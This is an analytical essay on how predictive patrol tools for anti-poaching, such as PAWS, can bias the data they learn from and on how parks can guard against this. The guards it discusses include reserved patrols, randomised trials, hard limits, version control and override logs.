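Adaptive management works only if results can show managers that they were wrong. A decision tool influences which results managers collect, so it can make their mistakes harder to detect even when its forecasts are good. Ranger patrols are a clear example, because the snares that rangers find this month affect where they look next month.

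### Patrols that confirm the map

In many parks, poachers set wire snares and rangers walk patrols to find and remove them. More than 1,000 protected areas use the Spatial Monitoring and Reporting Tool (SMART) to record patrol routes and what rangers find. According to Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020), an update to SMART added the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS), a program that uses these records to predict where poachers might go next.

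Suppose the north and the south of a park each hold 10 snares, and poachers replace any that rangers remove. The park has 100 patrols a month and sends 60 north and 40 south, because somebody thought the north had more snares. Rangers find 6 snares in the north and 4 in the south. If a program divides the next month's patrols in proportion to those finds, it sends 60 north and 40 south again, and the records will keep supporting the old guess indefinitely. If it sends every patrol to the area with more finds, rangers find 10 snares in the north and none in the south, and nobody learns that the two areas hold the same number.

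Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that police can have the same problem. They represent a program's crime estimates as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day the program draws a ball, sends an officer to that neighbourhood and returns the ball, adding another of the same colour if the officer discovers a crime. If crime is equally common in both places, the long-run split of visits is random, and its likely values depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. If the officer discovers a crime on 10 per cent of visits to one neighbourhood and 11 per cent of visits to the other, the program ends up sending the officer only to the second.

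Reports from residents reduce this effect, because they arrive wherever the officer is. The first neighbourhood's long-run share of visits is then

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − cκ ),

where c is its true share of the crime. The number κ is the total rate of residents' reports divided by the gap between the two discovery rates, after multiplying each by its weight in the data. If reports have a tenth of the weight and match the true crime rates, κ is (0.1 × 0.21) / (0.9 × 0.01) = 2.33. The first neighbourhood has 48 per cent of the crime but gets 38 per cent of the visits.

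Parks often have no such reports. Dobson, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting deterrence from patrol data*, point out that the main evidence is often the patrols' own records, which are inevitably biased. Emogor (2025), in *How can we … use machine learning to enhance anti-poaching measures?*, describes collecting an independent record by giving 120 hand-held GPS units to hunters in Nigeria, to record where they go and where they catch animals. He hopes to compare these tracks with ranger patrols in the same places.

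Dividing the snares found by the number of patrols would correct for the 60–40 split, since 6 snares in 60 patrols is the same rate as 4 in 40. This doesn't work for an area that gets no patrols, because it has no rate to calculate.

### Field tests of predicted patrols

*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) reports tests of PAWS in two parks. The researchers picked places that rangers had rarely patrolled, sorted them by predicted risk and did not tell the rangers which group a place belonged to. These are the results for cells of one square kilometre:

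| Park | Predicted risk | Cells patrolled | Cells with signs of poaching | Distance walked per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Uganda (2017–18) | High | 54 | 23 (43%) | 5.0 km |
| | Medium | 55 | 12 (22%) | 2.1 km |
| | Low | 23 | 3 (13%) | 2.5 km |
| Srepok, Cambodia (first trial, 2018–19) | High | 42 | 14 (33%) | 2.5 km |
| | Medium | 40 | 5 (13%) | 2.8 km |
| | Low | 36 | 0 | 2.3 km |

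In Srepok, rangers searched the three groups about equally hard, so the difference in finds is good evidence that the predictions work. A second trial there gave a similar result. In Murchison Falls, they walked about twice as far in each high-risk cell as in the others. Per 100 kilometres, they found poaching in about 9 high-risk cells and 10 medium-risk ones, so much of the gap between those groups may come from extra searching. (This comparison is a little unfair to the high-risk group, because a cell counts once however many snares it holds.)

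*Stay Ahead of Poachers* concludes from Srepok that rangers can confidently spend less time in low-risk areas. But finding nothing in 36 cells is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8 per cent, and the rate may rise once poachers notice that rangers no longer come.

The patrol planner in the same paper could make the problem worse. It scores a cell by

U = g × (1 − βν),

where g is the predicted chance of finding poaching, ν is the uncertainty of that prediction on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how cautious the planner is. With β above zero, rangers go less often to places with uncertain predictions, and those tend to be the places they have rarely visited. The paper reports that planning this way improves detection by 30 per cent on average, but that figure comes from scoring the plans with the same formula and not from patrols. It also notes that managers could do the opposite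 and send patrols to uncertain places to reduce the bias in their data.

Managers guard against this distortion by reserving some patrols for places that the program ranks low. In the two-area park, 90 patrols in the north would find about 9 snares, and 10 in the south would find about 1. The rates are equal, so managers could see that the south deserves as many patrols as the north. They would need several months to be sure, because ten patrols that find one snare on average have more than a one-in-three chance of finding none.

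Xu, Bondi and colleagues (2020), in *Dual-Mandate Patrols*, simulated a park with 100 possible poaching sites, of which rangers could protect ten. A program that relied only on past data needed six years of it to identify the ten most important sites. Their alternative, LIZARD, adds a bonus to each site's average finds:

bonus = √( 3 ln t / 2n ),

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of visits to that site at a given level of effort. After 100 rounds, a site with 90 visits gets a bonus of 0.28 and a site with 10 visits gets 0.83, so rangers return to the neglected site unless its record is much worse. LIZARD also lowers the bonus for a neglected site that resembles well-studied ones, for example in slope or distance from a river, which saves some wasted visits.

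*Game Theory on the Ground* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) found that more patrols in one area deter poaching there in the next period, but that poachers then move to neighbouring areas. The reserved patrols should therefore include the areas next to each hotspot. Dobson and colleagues found in simulations that the usual check for deterrence, a plot of finds per unit of patrol effort against patrol effort, is unreliable.

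### Recommendations that never vary

Without a decision tool, managers' choices vary partly by accident, as when budgets shrink, a new superintendent arrives, or a nervous official closes a lake a year early. An optimiser removes most of this variation because it always picks the highest-scoring option, however small the lead. More years of data may then leave rival explanations untested, as happened during the duck managers' long run of liberal seasons.

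The patrol records have a similar gap. In Murchison Falls, the program's predictions were less certain at high levels of patrol effort because rangers had rarely patrolled any cell that hard. If managers followed the same plan every year, they would be no better able to tell whether doubling the patrols in a cell is worthwhile.

Managers can guard against this with planned contrast, which means deciding in advance to use different options in comparable places or years. This sacrifices least when two options score nearly the same. Alternating between the top two flow options on the Tallapoosa would have lowered the score by about a tenth of a per cent, by the model's estimate. An agency could adopt a rule that if the second-best option scores within 2 per cent of the best and the rival models disagree about its effects, managers choose between the two by lottery and record the odds. Analysts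 need the odds later to estimate how a different policy would have done.

A park could apply the same idea to patrol effort. Suppose it chooses 20 similar blocks, far enough apart that poachers are unlikely to move from one to another. Rangers clear them all of snares, then patrol ten of them, chosen at random, three times as often as the rest. After two months they clear every block again, and a month later they search all 20 equally hard. If heavy patrolling deters poachers for a while, the rangers should find fewer new snares in those ten blocks. Without the equal search at the end, they might find more snares there simply because they had looked harder.

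### What the objective leaves out

The PAWS planner gets a payoff of 1 for every attack that rangers thwart. A patrol that frightens poachers away before they set any snares finds nothing and scores zero, although that is better for the animals. If the tool then moved the patrols elsewhere and the poachers came back, the area would start scoring again.

Emogor, who is developing a similar tool with the Harvard professor behind PAWS, wants patrols to deter poaching instead of removing snares that may already have killed. Many communities near parks depend on wildlife for food and income. He also plans to estimate what they would lose if patrols became more effective, which snare counts don't measure, and give the figures to policymakers.

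Enforcement can also do more direct harm. Pulitzer Center's *The War on Poaching Has Gone Full Tech Dystopia* (2026) cites research in two villages beside Kruger National Park in South Africa, where 89 and 99 per cent of respondents reported armed raids on homes. A Kruger spokesperson said the parks agency was not aware of the allegations. The article is about surveillance and militarised enforcement and does not test predicted patrols, so it is not evidence that PAWS causes such harm. But an objective function that counts only snares gives the same score to two patrols that each remove ten snares, even if one of them also beats a suspect.

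An omission can even defeat the stated objective. Manley, Povak and colleagues (2026) write in *Meeting the moment* that fire policy in the western United States has concentrated on protecting the edge where houses meet forest. If managers treat only that edge, hazardous conditions persist elsewhere, and severe fires become more likely to burn into the communities. They cite a study in which home losses fell most when managers treated both the surroundings of the houses and the wider landscape. A planning tool that counted only work near houses would not recommend the combination.

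One guard is a hard limit, like the one on eagle nests at Denali or the proposed minimum stock for harvesting female horseshoe crabs. Hard limits suit values that people refuse to trade off or that nobody can express in numbers.

Managers can also hold back extreme recommendations until people have examined them. They need to define "extreme" in advance, for example as an option outside the range of the past ten years or a state outside the range of the tool's training data. The learned walleye policy, with its years of closure followed by a burst of heavy fishing, would meet that definition, and managers would then consult the anglers before closing the lake. However, this check catches only extremes in what the tool measures. A house raid doesn't make a snare count look extreme, so a park would have to record complaints as part of its monitoring and ask the villages what limits they want.

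### When the system and the tool change together

Patrol records go out of date quickly. Some parks have up to 20 years of them, but Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Against Poaching*, trained their model on at most the latest three years, because staffing, the prices of illegal wildlife products and land use had all changed. They couldn't combine parks to get more data, because poaching patterns and landscapes differ too much. Where patrols rarely find poaching, discarding old records leaves few examples to train on. Six years of patrols in Srepok produced 43,269 data points, of which only 155 recorded poaching, so a three-year window would contain roughly 80 records of poaching.

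Non-stationarity also makes it hard to choose a model. Kong and colleagues' model had the best average score in both Ugandan parks they studied, but another neural network did clearly better on the 2019 data from Murchison Falls. Forests may be changing even faster. According to Manley and colleagues, nearly a quarter of California's forest has burned in the past ten years, so records from before then are partly out of date.

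In a changing system, managers can easily credit or blame the tool for changes that have other causes. In October 2017, rangers at a reserve in China followed a model's predictions for two days and found 22 snares. Between November and February, they made 34 more patrols and found 7. *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018) reports that the rangers attributed the drop to China becoming less tolerant of poaching that year. They may be right, but the predictions may also have been poor, the first patrols may have already cleared most of the snares, or the poachers may have moved. The test can't separate these explanations.

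*Stay Ahead of Poachers* criticises an early PAWS trial for comparing one month's finds with historical averages, since other things may have changed. It then highlights the removal of more than 1,000 snares in a month at Srepok, where rangers typically removed two or three hundred. The same objection applies, because the park had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016. The comparison between risk groups is much stronger evidence, since the same rangers patrolled all the groups in the same month.

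The problem gets worse if the tool changes at the same time as the policy. Suppose a park installs a retrained program and hires more rangers in the same month, and the share of patrolled cells with snares then rises from 20 to 30 per cent. Either change could be the cause. If the park has kept a copy of the old program, both versions can rank the cells before the season, and rangers can search 100 cells that only the new version recommends and 100 that only the old one does. If they find snares in 30 of the first group and 29 of the second, the retraining made little difference, and the rise came from something else.

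Managers also need a log of every prediction, with its date and the version of the tool, so they can tell whether the tool is drifting. An unbiased tool should predict too high about half the time, so five predictions in a row would all be too high by chance only once in 32 tries. Checking five predictions takes five months with monthly patrol data, but five years with yearly counts.

Updates to the tool should follow a fixed schedule and not coincide with changes in rules, budgets or survey methods. If a change such as a disease outbreak can't wait for the next date, staff can update the tool at once and run the old version beside it for a season. Asking people in the field also helps. Rangers at Srepok told the researchers that poaching varies with the season, and the researchers then trained separate models for the dry and rainy months.

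### Following the advice and answering for it

Agencies often rely on a person to catch the tool's mistakes, but experiments suggest that people find it difficult to disagree with the tool at the right moments.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested selective prediction on camera-trap pictures from the Serengeti. Their program decided whether each picture contained an animal and passed the roughly 1 per cent it was likely to get wrong to a person. They estimated that this would cut the human work from 302 hours a month to about 3. In the experiment, 198 people recruited online each judged 80 of these hard pictures, half of which the program had got wrong.

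People did best, with 61.9 per cent correct, when told only that the program had deferred to them, compared with 58.4 per cent when given no information about the program. When they saw only the program's answer and it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 41.9 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Their accuracy on the same kind of picture in the other conditions was 50.6 per cent. Wrong answers lowered accuracy more than right answers raised it. Bondi and colleagues think this is because people and the program tend to do badly on the same pictures, so people see wrong answers when they are already unsure. The researchers do not expect the exact results to hold for other data or for experts.

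Other experiments support this. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants followed advice from an algorithm more closely than almost identical advice from a person. Letting them adjust the advice made them more willing to use the algorithm but reduced accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. These figures don't transfer directly to a fisheries office, but they give reason to doubt that experience would fully protect a biologist from the same error.

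One safeguard is for managers to write down their own prediction before they see the tool's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, supports the same practice with language models.

Deference also makes responsibility unclear, because managers can blame the developers for a bad outcome and the developers can reply that they only offered advice. Manley and colleagues write that decision tools are meant to make decisions transparent, but some officials want to keep their discretion, especially when a decision is highly visible. An agency can reduce the ambiguity about responsibility by naming one person to sign each decision, including decisions to follow the tool's recommendation.

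That person should also record every override, with the recommendation, the option chosen, the reason and, later, the outcome. If an agency asks for reasons only when staff override the tool, they may learn that agreeing is safer, so it should sometimes ask for reasons when they agree.

An override log has a serious gap because managers see the outcome only of the option they chose. When there are many small decisions, they can fill this gap by choosing between the options at random. Suppose a chief ranger disagrees with the program about 40 patrols in a season. The park sends 20 of them, picked at random, where the chief wants and the other 20 where the program recommends. If the chief's patrols find snares 14 times and the program's find them 5 times, the chief probably knows something that is missing from the program's data. Managers can't do this with a single yearly harvest limit, but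 they can still check each side's predictions for the chosen option against the outcome.

### Running the tool beside current practice

The tests in Murchison Falls and Srepok compared places the program ranked high with places it ranked low, but did not compare the program's plan with the rangers' own. In Murchison Falls the rangers put more effort into the high-risk cells without knowing which those were, which the researchers took as a sign that the predictions agreed with expert knowledge. After a field visit in Belize, SMART reported that rangers already knew some of the predicted high-risk areas well, while others were off the trail. The tool may therefore add a lot to the rangers' judgement or very little.

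An agency can answer that question with a trial run before it depends on the tool. In the simplest version, staff log the tool's recommendations without showing them to managers, who decide as usual. This is inexpensive and shows how accurate the forecasts are and how often the recommendations differ from the managers' decisions. It can't show what would have happened under recommendations that nobody followed.

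Next, the park randomly assigns similar areas to the tool's plan or the rangers' usual plan, with equal effort in both. Kong and colleagues propose pilots in which rangers spend equal effort in each risk group without knowing which group is which, followed by a phased roll-out and regular updates. The roll-out also allows a comparison, as long as some areas keep the old practice for a while. The areas need space between them, or poachers displaced from one area will distort the results in another.

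Such trials have to be large. Suppose rangers find poaching in 25 per cent of the cells they choose themselves and in 33 per cent of the cells the program chooses, the latter being the rate in Srepok's high-risk group. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the park would need to patrol about 500 cells under each plan. The first Srepok trial covered 118 cells in total.

### Proposed principles and the five distortions

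Ammar and colleagues set out six principles for AI in applied ecology, covering testing, transparency, evidence from the internet, uneven impacts, control over data and proportionate use. They give checks and actions for each. Here is how Ammar and colleagues' proposals apply to a tool that recommends options:

| Distortion | What the principles ask for | What the tool also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data confirm the tool | Tests on held-out or newly collected data | Effort reserved for places the tool ranks low |
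| Recommendations never vary | Clear questions, and enough sampling to answer them | Planned contrast between options |
| The objective omits a value | Objectives defined early; consent and authority for communities | Hard limits and review of extreme recommendations |
| System and tool change together | Documented versions; new tests before use in a new setting | Frozen copies, and updates kept apart from policy changes |
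| People defer to the tool | Expert review; duties for researchers, agencies, funders and others | A named decision-maker and recorded overrides |

The principles best address omitted values, because they require asking the people affected. They are weakest on the first two distortions, since data that rangers collected where the tool sent them cannot test it independently, and the principles do not require an agency to try a second option. The British Bat Survey, the paper's worked example, does not test this weakness because its program does not determine where people record. The principles also rely heavily on expert review, even though the paper warns about cognitive off-loading.

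Chapman and colleagues add that most ethical guidelines for algorithms come from the Global North, and they are concerned about whose values the guidelines contain. This is a practical concern for patrol tools, because many of the parks that test them are in Africa and southeast Asia.

### What the guards cost

A park can estimate how many finds it would lose by reserving some searches for low-risk cells. Rangers in Murchison Falls who searched 100 high-risk cells would expect finds in about 43 of them, and moving ten of those searches to low-risk cells would lower the number to about 40. At the Srepok rates, it would fall from 33 to 30. Reserving a tenth of the searches therefore reduces finds by about 7 to 10 per cent, and any snare left in place may kill an animal. Xu and colleagues, who designed LIZARD partly to limit such losses, warn that managers may lose faith in a tool that performs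 poorly at the start.

Hard limits reduce the harvest in years when they turn out to have been unnecessary. Frozen copies take little storage, but comparing two versions in the field requires patrols. Written overrides take a few minutes each, and officials may worry that opponents will quote their reasons in court. A split trial is the most burdensome guard, because if the tool helps, half of the park goes without it until the trial ends, and someone has to design and analyse the trial.

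A reserve with eight rangers doesn't have the staff to do all of this. It could start by logging predictions and naming a decision-maker, then set aside one patrol in ten. Split trials make more sense for a network of parks, since twenty parks could reach 500 cells under each plan with only 25 per plan from each park.
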